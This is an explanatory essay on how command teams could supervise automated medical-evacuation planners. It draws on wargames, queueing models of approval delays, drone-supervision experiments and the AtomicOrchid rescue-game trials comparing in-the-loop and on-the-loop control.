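The wargame gives students one to two hours to plan and up to three hours to run the evacuation on linked laptops. Each group shares a laptop, and one member moves the group's vehicles. The students also have a large canvas map with magnetic icons, whiteboards and any spreadsheets they set up. Instructors can stop the groups from talking to each other, create a mass-casualty event or hit a vehicle with artillery. A software opponent, trained by trial and error, places road obstacles and air-defence zones where they will delay patients. The score falls as patients take longer to reach surgery, and it drops by ten points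 for each death.

In April 2025, Fischer and colleagues studied one class of 32, mostly medevac pilots and medical operations officers who had received seven days of instruction. They split the class into two competing teams, which played a 90-minute battle across Oahu and Kauai with five helicopters, 16 ground ambulances and seven casualty collection points.

The published measurements come mainly from Team 1. On both islands, its urgent patients took far longer on average than their one-hour limit to reach surgery, while its priority patients met their four-hour limit. Fischer and colleagues suspect that nobody could have met the one-hour limit with so many casualties, so missing it doesn't by itself show that the team planned badly.

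Other results do point to bad planning. An observer noted that up to 40% of the ground vehicles were idle at any one time, although 79% of deaths happened before the patient reached a Role 1 facility on the same island, a trip an ambulance could have made. Team 1 also kept two Black Hawks on Oahu and one on Kauai for the whole game. By the end, 120 patients were waiting at one Oahu aid station, while a station on Kauai seldom had more than 20.

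The team also lost time over approvals. When patients began to accumulate at a collection point in eastern Oahu, the request for air support was slow to reach the people who could approve it, and helicopters arrived 100 game minutes later. The game's clock runs six to eight times as fast as a real one, so this was about 13 to 17 minutes in the classroom. The helicopters flew on game time but the students talked in real time, so the game exaggerates the delay caused by slow conversation. A real team with the same confusion would lose minutes, which is still bad for an urgent patient.

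Team 2 stuck to its helicopter plan and kept better track of patients. When casualties surged on Kauai, its response relieved that island but caused an overflow on Oahu. Both teams struggled with the mass-casualty event.

Afterwards, 78% of the students agreed that the game had made them more confident about planning decisions under time pressure. Their confidence is weak evidence that they got better at making these decisions, since each student played only once.

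The students did not supervise an automated planner, and Fischer and colleagues had no automated policy to compare them with. The study is mainly useful for separating problems that software might fix from those it wouldn't. A planner would probably have used the idle ambulances and considered moving a Black Hawk between islands, but it would not have shortened the approval chain unless commanders had changed who approves what. Fischer and colleagues are building a version called MEDEVAC-X in which algorithms can play. They could use it to test whether software does better than the students, and perhaps whether students supervising software do better than both.

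### Six ways to control a planner

A command team that had a planner would spend less time dispatching and more time steering. It would have six main ways to do so, listed here from the loosest hold on any one flight to the tightest:

1. Set goals. The team tells the planner what to value, such as how much delay for a priority patient is acceptable to save an urgent patient one minute.
2. Set limits. The team rules some plans out, for example by closing a valley to flights or requiring one helicopter to stay on Kauai.
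3. Watch. The team compares the planner's orders with what its members know. This changes nothing by itself, but the team can't use the remaining three methods sensibly without it.
4. Veto. The team cancels an order. The patient still needs transport, so a veto without an alternative just makes the patient wait.
5. Edit. The team changes part of an order, such as the destination, and the planner reworks the rest.
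6. Take over. The team dispatches by hand, either on one island or everywhere.

The team can set goals and limits before the fighting starts. These need no attention during the fighting and still apply if the radio link fails, but they only cover problems that somebody foresaw. If unexpected fog fills a valley, for example, the team needs a veto or an edit, which requires a working link, a free officer and an open intervention window.

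Taking over everything is the team's strongest option, but it is often the worst one in a crisis because the team would have more patients than it could keep track of, as the students did in the wargame.

### Is it enough to state the commander's intent?

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that armed forces should control machines mainly through goals and limits. They are responding to meaningful human control, the requirement that people have enough knowledge, time and power for a machine's action to count as theirs. In their view, this requirement leads to close supervision, which slows the machine down and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

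Armies already have another way of directing human subordinates, called mission command. The commander explains the mission's purpose, the intended result and the limits, and the subordinate works out how to do it. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to direct machines in the same way, and illustrate the idea with a fictional casualty.

In the story, a soldier needs surgery at once, but headquarters refuses to send a helicopter because of enemy air defences. The commander puts the soldier on an unmanned ground vehicle, which offers three routes that trade speed against concealment. The commander picks the middle one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, to report if its risk of detection rises above normal, and to send a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey time.

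The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust, which carries a 2–3% penalty, and tells the commander. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without approval. The commander receives the report partway through the detour and approves the change, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

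Under almost any sensible rule, the vehicle would have taken the detour, because the patient was stable and the alternative was to wait in front of the tree. If the journey was supposed to take an hour, the 5% limit allowed three extra minutes and the detour added just over four.

Even so, the order was ambiguous. It required the vehicle to report a longer delay but didn't specify what to do if nobody answered. The commander might have meant "tell me and keep going" or "wait for my answer", and the vehicle had to choose between them. If the commander had set the limit because friendly artillery was due to shell the area a few minutes later, the same decision could have killed the patient. Commanders can prevent this particular problem by stating what the machine should do about each limit when it can't reach them.

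Deciding what to do is harder when the goals conflict. Suppose the patient starts to deteriorate, and a faster route would save ten minutes but might reveal the platoon's position. The choice depends on how much danger to the platoon the commander would accept to save that time. A sergeant who has served with the commander for a year could make a decent guess. Software might interpret the order correctly and still have no basis for choosing, because the order didn't cover this trade-off. Somebody would have to supply the trade-off as a number, or the software would have to estimate it from the commander's earlier choices.

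The machine also needs the facts that the intent depends on. It can't follow even a clear instruction like "Take them wherever the surgeons are free" without data on which surgeons are free.

So a commander's intent is enough only when the machine also has the relevant facts and information about which limits it may break and how the commander would trade one goal against another, or can at least detect what information it lacks. Hepworth and colleagues offer little evidence that machines can do this. In 2020, Robert Bunker considered whether machines can work with a commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, and answered "yes and no" to each. Hepworth and colleagues raise all three answers to "yes", relying heavily on the vignette, but they wrote it themselves, so it can only illustrate the idea. They acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only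 on the human side, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

One practical test would be to give the commander and the machine the same difficult cases before a mission and count how often their decisions differ. If they differ often, the commander should set tighter limits on the machine or make more of the decisions personally.

The argument is strongest when the link is down, because a vehicle that follows good instructions is much better than one that stops with a dying soldier on board. It is weaker as a reason to give up the veto while the radio works. Even in the story, the commander receives updates throughout and can intervene for most of the trip.

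### How many machines can one person handle?

Every veto or edit takes somebody's attention. The usual measure of how far that attention stretches is fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise before some are left waiting. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it along with neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. The standard formula is:

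fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each search drone can work alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of an operator's time, the operator can attend to four others while the first works alone. One operator can therefore manage five drones, a number called the fan-out (8/2 + 1 = 5). *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same reasoning to find the largest team that one person can manage.

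The formula assumes identical machines that work independently and always need help after the same interval. It also assumes that the operator switches between them instantly and knows exactly when each one needs attention. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) question that last assumption in *Fan-Out Revisited*. They distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. If the operator in the example doesn't trust the drones and checks each one after four minutes, the fan-out drops to 4/2 + 1 = 3, even though the drones haven't changed.

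*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seems to contradict Perkins and colleagues. It found, using mathematics and simulation, that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as fan-out predicts, and that the order in which the operator helps the robots can make it bigger. Both studies could be right, because a simulated operator can follow a good schedule without misjudging any of the robots. The simulations show what is possible with good scheduling, while Perkins and colleagues' findings are closer to what people actually do.

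Fan-out is a poor fit for crewed helicopters, because a Black Hawk keeps working when the command team is attending to something else. The demand on the team's attention depends on how many decisions it has to check, and a queueing model describes that better.

### The cost of approving everything

In *Human-in-the-loop vehicle routing policies for dynamic environments*, Savla, Temple and Frazzoli model a system in which unmanned vehicles gather information about targets and human operators classify each target as friend or foe. The operators' load is the rate at which targets arrive multiplied by the average time needed to classify one, divided by the number of operators. If the load is above 1, the backlog grows without limit. Delays become very long as the load approaches 1, because the formula for the minimum delay under heavy load divides by one minus the load.

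Suppose one officer has to approve every order from an evacuation planner and spends an average of two minutes on each. The officer can then review at most 30 orders an hour. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from an order's arrival to its approval is 1/(30 − orders per hour) hours.

| Orders per hour | Share of time the officer is busy | Average time from arrival to approval |
|---|---|---|
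| 6 | 20% | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes |

Increasing the load from 20 orders an hour to 27 adds about a third more work but more than triples the delay, because an officer who is busy 90% of the time has little spare time to clear a backlog.

This model assumes that orders arrive at random around a steady average rate, that review times vary widely (an exponential distribution), and that one officer reviews the orders in sequence, without a break, for long enough that the averages settle. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average delay would be 4 minutes at 20 orders an hour and 11 minutes at 27. Bursts lengthen the delays. If 15 orders arrived together after a mass-casualty event, the last would wait half an hour for approval and the average would be 16 minutes, even if no other orders arrived that hour.

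The rates in the planning studies are much lower than 20 an hour. Jenkins's main scenario had two requests an hour, and the busiest had six. At six an hour, an order would take two and a half minutes to get approved, including half a minute of waiting. For helicopter dispatch alone, one officer could probably approve every order most of the time. The queue becomes a serious problem in a mass-casualty event or a much larger battle, or when the same officer also has to approve ambulance moves, exchange points and diversions.

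An officer who moves from in the loop to on the loop still has a queue of orders to check. Patients no longer wait for approval, but each check still takes two minutes. If the intervention window is five minutes and the officer checks orders in sequence, then under the same assumptions the officer would finish too late for 43% of orders at 20 an hour, and for 78% at 27. The officer would in effect be out of the loop for those flights. The officer could do better by skipping orders whose window has closed and starting with those most likely to be wrong, if the screen shows which those are.

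### Why team structure matters

The effect of adding a second officer depends on whether one or both must approve each order. At 27 orders an hour, the average delay falls from 20 minutes to about two and a half if the officers share the queue and either can approve an order. It rises to 40 minutes if both must approve every order, one after the other.

Medical staff choose the aircraft and operations staff authorise the launch, which is closer to the slower arrangement. There are good reasons for this division, but commanders should know that it can delay launches when requests come quickly. They could keep it for dangerous flights and authorise safe ones in advance.

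If officers share the work by island, with one checking Oahu and another checking Kauai, neither may notice that a helicopter would do more good on the other island. Somebody, probably the brigade surgeon, has to look at the whole map instead of joining the reviews.

Few experiments test arrangements like these. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teams, 34 of which paired one person with one AI system. Some paired several people with one AI system, and others paired one person with several, but none combined several people with several AI systems. The most common human job was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision, which is in-the-loop control.

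The gap is probably smaller than it appears from those numbers, because Hughes and Habli searched only for papers that use the phrase "human-AI team", which would miss much of the older research on supervising robots. Still, most of what they found is very different from a brigade surgeon, two regulators and three platoon leaders supervising one planner.

### Experiments with a few drones

Research on drones gives better evidence about how much one person can supervise. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) asked 41 people to work with four simulated drones searching for soldiers along possible convoy routes. The drones flew themselves and photographed about two dozen targets in five minutes, or about one every 12 seconds. A person or a machine then had to label each target as friendly, enemy or neutral.

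Each participant tried four versions. In the manual version, the person chose every label. In the advice version, the drone suggested a label but the person had to enter it. In the consent version, which is in-the-loop control, the drone filled in the label and the person confirmed or changed it. In the veto version, which is on-the-loop control, the drone labelled and confirmed the target by itself, and the person could go back and correct it.

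Participants identified more targets correctly with the consent and veto versions than with the manual and advice versions, and reported less stress and a lower workload. Overall scores for consent and veto did not differ significantly, but participants corrected more of the drones' wrong labels with consent than with veto, and found more of the targets the drones had missed. They chose the wrong convoy route four times with the manual version, twice with veto, once with consent and never with advice.

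Differences of one or two people out of 41 mean very little, and each mission contained only two wrong labels and two missed targets. The finding about corrections is more believable because it has a simple explanation. People had to open every target to confirm it in the consent version, but could leave the list alone in the veto version. On-the-loop dispatch may carry the same risk, because an order also goes ahead if nobody opens it. However, the task was far more hurried than evacuation planning, with one target every 12 seconds.

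Software can also help supervisors decide where to look. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built an adviser for one operator searching for missing people with six simulated drones. Software replayed each of a small number of recorded human sessions many times with slight changes, such as a different action at some point, to produce about 1,000 artificial sessions. A model trained on these sessions estimates how much each possible action will help in the long run, and the operator sees up to three of the best.

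With the adviser, operators found 20% more targets and scanned 26.2% more of the search area. Their workload scores barely changed, at 57.5 with the adviser and 58.9 without it. Part of the improvement may come from operators adjusting the drones' search settings more often, 6.75 times per session with the adviser and 2.25 times without it.

This is a promising result for command teams because the adviser took no decisions away from the operator. The evidence that it would let one person handle more drones is weaker. Participants thought they could manage 7.5 drones with it and 6.8 without it, but nobody tested them with more than six. Barr and colleagues also point out that some useful actions depend on information that the adviser lacks, such as the meaning of an intelligence message. A medevac adviser would similarly lack information given in a phone call from a hospital.

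The number of machines can also change during a mission, for example when a helicopter breaks down or another officer hands over an area. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect workload in 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of coloured drones in which one drone disappeared, then named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload. The number of drones changed between clips.

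When the swarm shrank by two drones, people tended to report a higher workload than when it had been the smaller size all along, apparently because the effort of watching the larger swarm carried over. This effect disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy fell after increases. An overloaded officer may therefore not feel immediate relief when a commander takes away a couple of missions. Hunt and colleagues accept that the experiment is far from real supervision, where software can detect a missing drone and people would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with unexpected problems.

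### One person and a hundred robots

Some older research suggests that people struggle with as few as three drones when each needs a lot of control. Yet in field exercises for DARPA, the US military's research agency, one person ran a swarm of more than 100. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the workload of these "swarm commanders" at Army training sites built to look like towns. The designers had aimed for as many as 250 vehicles. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the team ended up with 183: 44 ground robots and 139 small aircraft.

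The commanders chose from prepared "plays" and made small adjustments, rather than steering the vehicles themselves. In an account by Oregon State University, Adams compared these plays to a quarterback's. One play could direct many robots, so the number of decisions did not grow as fast as the number of robots.

The commanders completed their missions and were overloaded only 3% of the time in one especially demanding exercise, according to IEEE Spectrum. Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology that the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. ZME Science reports that the overload often came more from having to invent new tactics or reassign tasks than from the number of robots.

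This test used real robots outdoors, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation that one trained person can direct a very large swarm. But completing the mission doesn't show that the person would notice when a robot was about to do something wrong, and the workload figures don't measure that either.

Armies are now testing smaller swarms with their own soldiers. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) describes a US live-fire test in which one soldier supervised three strike drones as they attacked separate targets at the same time. The drones can continue their task if they lose contact with the soldier, who would then be out of the loop. The British Army has completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones, according to Dstl, the UK government's defence laboratory.

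An evacuation team couldn't expect to supervise a hundred patients the way Adams's commanders supervised a hundred robots. Most robots in a play are interchangeable, but each patient has different injuries, a different time limit and perhaps a different best hospital, so the team can't check one order and assume that the next twenty are fine. Plays might still work for routine tasks, such as shuttling ambulances between an aid station and an exchange point, which would leave the team more time for urgent cases.

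The 3% figure also looks less reassuring in evacuation. Over a three-hour battle it is about five minutes, which could be all the time available to intervene in a launch. Those minutes would probably come just after the plan had failed, while the team was making a new one, so someone other than the person replanning should be watching the planner's orders then.

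## Does approving every assignment work better than supervising?

An officer takes the same time to check an order whether it has already gone out or is waiting for approval. It is less clear whether the people being rescued do better when orders wait for approval. Few experiments have tested this with a planner that directs real people.

The closest evidence comes from two field trials of a rescue game, described in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017). This was a different team from the one that built the medevac wargame. An automated planner directed players on foot while headquarters watched in the first trial and approved each assignment in the later one. Players completed 72% of the approved assignments, compared with 41% of those the planner sent out by itself. But the people watching had no button to stop an order, so the trials are weaker evidence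 against on-the-loop control than the difference in completion rates might seem.

### A rescue game with a radioactive cloud

The game, AtomicOrchid, begins with an imaginary explosion that releases a growing, drifting cloud of radioactive gas. Players have 30 minutes to carry virtual targets to a safe zone before the cloud covers the area. In the first trial, the area was a 400-metre square of a university campus, with a lake, buildings and footpaths. Players had to physically run around it because the researchers wanted them to be tired and short of time.

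Each player is a medic, a transporter, a soldier or a firefighter, and each type of target needs two players with particular roles. For example, a soldier and a transporter can move fuel, but an animal needs a medic and a soldier, so players have to keep changing partners. Their phones show a map of targets and teammates and the radiation level where they are standing, but only headquarters can see the whole cloud. A player who absorbs too much radiation dies in the game.

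The planner uses a Markov decision process for several people at once, which Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2016) developed in *Human–agent collaboration for disaster response*. Based on everyone's position and health and a forecast of the cloud, it picks pairs, targets and routes to rescue as many targets as possible with little walking. To prepare for refusals, it first computes the best plan assuming everybody obeys, then uses that plan to work out alternatives for each combination of people who might say no.

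Jiang, Fischer and colleagues (2014), in *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams*, tested the planner in simulation before giving it to people. It completed 71% of the tasks, and all the simulated responders survived. A greedy method completed 41% of the tasks, and none of its responders survived. Another short-sighted method completed 65%, but only a quarter of its responders survived.

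### When the planner gave the orders

Sixteen people, mostly students, played the on-the-loop version in two sessions. The planner sent assignments straight to their phones and made a new plan whenever a pair delivered a target or somebody rejected a task. A colleague of the researchers ran headquarters in each session to imitate an experienced coordinator.

The planner sent 51 assignments. The players accepted 24 of them (47%) and rejected 11. At least one of the two players never responded to the remaining 16. They completed 21. Some pairs did the task without pressing the accept button, so the acceptance rate understates how often players followed assignments. Jiang and colleagues count 30 as followed.

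| What the assignment required | Assignments | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| A new target for an existing pair | 23 | 21 (91%) |
| A new partner after finishing a task | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Dropping a task already under way | 18 | 4 (22%) |

Most of the interruptions also required a new partner. Distance made players less likely to follow an assignment, and they followed only one of the seventeen that paired them with somebody far away.

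One player, called AW in the transcripts, received five assignments with four different partners in two minutes. AW and the first partner had just set off for target 44 when headquarters announced that nobody could reach it. Four seconds later the planner assigned AW to target 44 again, with someone else. "It said 44 is not reachable, but I got it again, so, let's try," AW told the new partner. The planner then paired AW with the first partner again, still for target 44. AW and the second partner rejected that, but two more assignments arrived within about 20 seconds, each with a new partner. AW eventually walked off to find the last of these partners, and the second partner followed without a task. Another pair got so tired of interruptions that they agreed to ignore the planner completely.

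Headquarters knew something important about target 44, but its only tool was a text channel that all the players could read. Its two coordinators sent 147 messages over the two sessions, mostly about the cloud and safe routes. Only 16 were about who should do what, and players acted on five of those. The coordinators said afterwards that they felt they had supported the planner rather than taken control.

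The planner may be only part of the cause. In earlier sessions without a planner, headquarters also had little influence over the teams, because players rarely replied to its messages while running and watching their radiation levels.

### When headquarters approved each order

For the in-the-loop version, Fischer and colleagues gave headquarters a second screen and an extra person to run it. The coordinator asked for a plan when needed, reviewed the proposed assignments and then sent them. The coordinator could also change a proposal, stop a task, or tick a box marked "keep" so that the next plan would leave a pair unchanged. Players could still reject a task, but this now counted as a request that headquarters could refuse.

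Over two sessions the planner proposed 45 assignments. Headquarters approved 34 of them unchanged and added five of its own. Players accepted 30 of these 39 assignments (77%), rejected one and left eight without a full response. They completed 28.

The "keep" box let the coordinator prevent the kind of interruption that had annoyed AW. Two players, CE and KH, were walking towards target 3, but they had not both pressed "accept", so the planner treated them as free and proposed sending them to target 6. The coordinator saw on the map where they were going, ticked "keep" and asked for another plan. CE and KH never knew about the correction, which took 24 seconds from the first request to the final approval.

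Approval didn't slow the game down much, at least in the examples that Fischer and colleagues transcribed. In one on-the-loop example, a pair received their next task seven seconds after dropping off a target. In a similar in-the-loop example, the wait was 18 seconds. The coordinators had chosen the same next target more than a minute earlier, so they needed only two seconds to approve the proposal.

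Those quick checks made approval practical, because an officer who spent two minutes on each of the 39 approvals could not have kept up during the hour of play. But some checks were too quick. Fischer and colleagues saw headquarters approve plans without discussion and break up pairs that a small edit would have kept together. They describe this as complacency and link it to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should prompt doubt. They don't report how often it happened, so it is unclear how many of the 34 unchanged approvals involved a real check.

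### An override that killed two players

One session opened with all the players idle in the drop-off zone. The coordinator asked for a plan, received four assignments three seconds later, and called the plan "stupid" a second after that. Half a minute later, the coordinator had replaced the targets in three of the assignments with ones very close to the cloud, explaining to a colleague that "we should get the far ones first".

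Players finished only one of the three changed assignments. The changes led to two cancellations, and two players died trying to collect a target from the cloud.

The coordinator's idea was reasonable, because the targets nearest the cloud would be the first to become unreachable, just as the most badly wounded patients have the least time. But the planner already had a forecast of the cloud and an estimate of how long the players would take to walk there and back. The screen checked only that each pair had the right roles and that nobody had two tasks, so it gave no warning that the new plan might be deadly.

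When the coordinator protected CE and KH, they used a fact that the planner didn't have, whereas the coordinator who chose the far targets only had a different strategy. Two episodes can't prove a general rule, but they fit the earlier calculation with two helicopters, in which a commander should overrule the planner on strong new information and rarely on a hunch.

In the first trial, the planner sent its orders directly. If it had done so here, those two players would have received the original plan, and they might well have ignored a text message telling them to head for the cloud. Control over the orders prevented a pointless interruption for CE and KH, but it also allowed a bad idea to take effect.

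### Did approval cause the improvement?

Fischer and colleagues conclude that the in-the-loop arrangement was preferable, and suggest that such designs may suit situations where unforeseen problems arise. They are right to warn that changes to the interface and differences between the groups may have affected the comparison, and to caution against overgeneralising from it.

The biggest problem is that headquarters in the first version lacked the power that on-the-loop control requires, which is to stop or change an order. Its coordinators could only post messages that might be ignored, while the players held the veto. The trials therefore compared approval with something close to watching. They didn't test a planner that sent its orders at once while headquarters had working "stop", "edit" and "keep" buttons.

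The way the researchers counted assignments also favours approval. In the first trial they counted every assignment the planner produced, including bad ones. In the second they counted only what was left after headquarters removed or changed the proposals it disliked. A strict filter would raise the completion rate even if players rescued no more targets. If all 50 assignments in the second trial are counted, including those headquarters discarded, players completed 56% of them instead of 72%. The lead over the first trial then shrinks from 31 percentage points to 15, and a simple significance test suggests that a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. This count is probably too harsh, because headquarters replaced some discarded proposals with better ones within seconds. A fair figure would lie between 56% and 72%.

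The share of targets rescued avoids this problem, and it was almost the same, at 71.8% on the loop and 70% in the loop. This comparison is also imperfect, because the second trial had more targets. Players rescued 28 out of 40 in the second trial, while the figures for the first imply 23 out of 32. The approving teams therefore rescued five more targets in the same playing time, which favours them, but their targets were probably closer together because there were more of them on the same sort of campus.

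Many of the failures in the first trial came from the planner interrupting tasks already under way, which could have been fixed without requiring approval. It did this in 18 of its 51 assignments. Players followed 26 of the other 33 (79%), about the same as the 77% acceptance rate under approval. A rule against giving busy pairs new assignments might have produced much of the improvement by itself. Such a rule would also have changed every later plan, so the 79% is only a rough guide.

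The second trial differed in other ways. Players' phones showed each task on the map instead of only in text, which Fischer and colleagues think greatly reduced confusion about partners and targets. Players could exchange messages with headquarters about their own task instead of searching a public channel. Headquarters had an extra person. It also decided when to make a new plan, so the planner no longer reassigned everyone each time somebody finished a task.

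There were only two sessions of each kind. The published tests give p-values of 0.003 for both acceptance and completion, but they treat the assignments as independent, even though the same few players and coordinators handled all the assignments in a session and each decision affected the next. One unusually good coordinator or one stubborn pair could account for much of the gap.

The trials are good evidence that headquarters needs a direct way to change the plan, because text messages plainly failed, but poor evidence that every order should wait for approval. Testing a third version, with the same screen and staff but with orders that go out immediately, would help separate the effect of approval from the effect of direct control. This version might perform slightly worse, since CE and KH would have received the wrong order before anyone could withdraw it, but it would save the seconds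 that players spent waiting when the plan was fine.

### From players on foot to helicopters

The low compliance rates probably don't apply to medevac helicopters, because a crew stays together for the whole mission and flies under orders, while the players were volunteers who had to find a stranger across a campus. Casevac may be more like the game. Three soldiers with a truck may well refuse a planner's instruction to leave their own wounded and meet a medic from another unit, especially if they can't see the reason for it.

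Handovers between vehicles also require people from different places to meet. The crews in the Hawaii exercise managed this, but they had trained for months and knew in advance where to meet. It would be harder if a planner picked the exchange point during a battle, for two crews who had never worked together.

Changing orders is disruptive in medevac too, because each diversion makes a crew study a new landing zone and the medic at the first site plan for a longer wait. But in Jenkins's simulations, diverting helicopters already on their way got urgent patients to care sooner, so a medevac planner can't simply rule out diversions. The planner could divert a helicopter only when the expected benefit exceeds a threshold, such as five minutes for an urgent patient. The command team could raise that threshold if crews complained about constant changes.

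Rejecting an assignment can also change other people's assignments. In the first AtomicOrchid trial, rejections triggered six of the 25 new plans, and each new plan reassigned everybody. Jiang and colleagues found that players didn't seem to realise this. Many expected a rejection to restore the previous arrangement or give them a different partner, but it only stopped the planner from offering them that target for about a minute. In a brigade, one ambulance platoon that rejected a trip could likewise change the orders of several others, so the person rejecting it should know this beforehand.

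AtomicOrchid's headquarters also had much better information than a real one, because it could see the entire cloud and every player's position. Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues point out in *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* that responders in an actual disaster have to work out what is happening, partly from local people and other agencies, before they can send teams anywhere. The students in the medevac wargame struggled just to track their patients. An officer with outdated information will approve some bad orders and block some good ones, and a longer review won't help if the missing fact never reaches the officer.

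The case for approving each helicopter launch is good and doesn't depend on AtomicOrchid. Requests usually come slowly enough for one officer to check each launch, and a commander has to authorise it anyway. The case is weaker for ambulance moves and small route changes, which are more frequent and easier to reverse.

### Search-and-rescue drones

Drone teams avoid the social problems of AtomicOrchid, such as people refusing to leave their partners, but a person and a machine can give the same drone conflicting orders.

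*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes Drone Response, a system for emergency missions with several drones. Software on each drone moves from one task to the next when the drone's sensors detect something or a message arrives. A ground station coordinates the drones, allocates airspace and checks that mission plans are safe. People follow the mission on screens and can change its goals. In an emergency, or for a job the drones can't yet do alone, a person can take over with a handheld radio controller.

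Most of this is on-the-loop control, but Cleland-Huang and colleagues want people and drones to work together more closely. For instance, the drone would alert a person when its confidence was low and show how reliable its decisions were likely to be. This falls between approving every action and approving none, but it depends on the drone detecting when it is likely to be wrong. The AtomicOrchid planner would not have alerted anyone about target 44, because nothing in its data suggested a problem.

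The paper's warning about competing plans uses two airliner crashes as examples, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. In both, automatic software wrongly calculated that the nose was too high and pushed it down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. The designers had not included a way to detect that the crew and the software were giving opposing commands, and the software's commands prevailed.

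A medevac planner could cause a slower version of the same conflict. Suppose an officer learns that a hospital has no free surgeons and diverts a helicopter elsewhere. A minute later another mission ends, and the planner makes a new plan from its old hospital data and orders the helicopter to turn back. Manual changes therefore have to stay in force until a person releases them, as they did with the "keep" box in AtomicOrchid. The officer should also be able to enter the reason, or the planner will send the next helicopter to the same hospital.

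### Looking for hazards before a mission

Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues systematically examined such problems for small drones in *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*. They observe that moving from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control creates new kinds of error in how people and machines interact. A safety review that assesses the machine and the operator separately can miss these errors, because each may be responding sensibly to the information it has.

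They organise the dangers into hazard trees, which start from something that could go wrong and branch into its possible causes. An invented tree for a rescue might start with "a drone enters the path of a medevac helicopter". One branch could be that the operator took manual control without knowing the drone's height. Another could be that the operator let go of the controls, wrongly believing that the software had taken over again. Designers can then look for a way to prevent each cause. In user tests on a range of drone scenarios, the real trees covered the scenarios well and helped people to spot hazards.

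A tree can only include causes that somebody thinks of. *HIFuzz* (2023) adds a method from software testing called fuzzing, in which testers feed a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks. Here the inputs are human actions, expected and unexpected, during different drone tasks. A tester might check what happens when an operator switches a drone to manual control with the throttle at its lowest setting, or when two people send commands within the same second. The results then inform the safety analysis.

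*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) applies similar thinking at an earlier stage, using structured questions to help designers specify how people and drones will interact. An evacuation team could use the same approach. It would have to decide, for example, whether a patient regulator can change a destination without asking the brigade surgeon, and whose order to follow if they disagree.

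These methods should transfer to medevac better than any of the percentages from AtomicOrchid, because they don't depend on how willing a group of students was to change partners. They can reveal ways a system could fail, but estimating how often it will fail requires records of real missions.

### Errors in real disaster work

Murphy, Manzini and Peres studied small drone teams that flew after Hurricane Ian, using detailed logs from the first four days. They classed four of the 34 missions as terminal. Human error appeared in 27 of the other 30, and the remaining three were free of errors.

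The logs are evidence that adding a person to a process does not automatically make it safer. An approver can catch mistakes but can also make them. Most of the missions with errors were not terminal, so the number of errors alone is a poor measure of the harm they caused. Murphy and colleagues did not compare automated planners or different levels of control, so the logs can't be used to determine whether approval would have helped.

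They also define mission success to include formatting and labelling the pictures and getting them to the people running the response. Medical evacuation likewise depends on passing on information. A planner can choose the best helicopter and a good hospital, but the patient will still wait in a corridor if nobody tells the surgeons what to expect. A trial of medevac software should therefore measure the time until treatment starts as well as the time until the helicopter lands.

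In *Interactive Human-Drone Partnerships in Emergency Response Scenarios*, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2025) describe a later version of Drone Response in which the drones use their cameras to decide which areas to search first. The team trained a vision model to find a seven-foot aircraft lost in a cornfield and was developing a way for a person to guide a drone with gestures.

Finding a lost aircraft in a real field is a more convincing test than finding a target on a screen. But mistakes matter less in searching than in dispatch. A drone that searches the wrong row of corn can come back later, while a drone sent to the wrong place may be the only one available to someone who is bleeding.

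### Dividing the work at a wildfire

Al-Husseini and colleagues simulated a wildfire system whose level of control varies by task. It steers the surveillance drones but only advises the helicopter crew. The drones get new instructions every minute, while the planner recommends a drop only as often as the helicopter can refill, which depends on its speed and its distance from the water source.

Both halves share a map of the fire's estimated location. It covers about ten acres, divided into 10,000 squares, and the drones update it as they fly. California's fire service also uses ten acres to judge its first response, aiming to keep 95% of fires below that size. The planner penalises drone positions that are too close to the helicopter or to each other, so the crew doesn't have to keep track of the drones as well as the fire.

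In the simulations, this arrangement outperformed standard firefighting techniques and a short-sighted planner by up to 242% on moderate fires and up to 60% on fast ones. The planner assumes its map is accurate, which Al-Husseini and colleagues found caused an acceptable amount of error. Simulations can't show how often a real pilot would follow the recommended drop points, and people in AtomicOrchid didn't always do what the planner expected.

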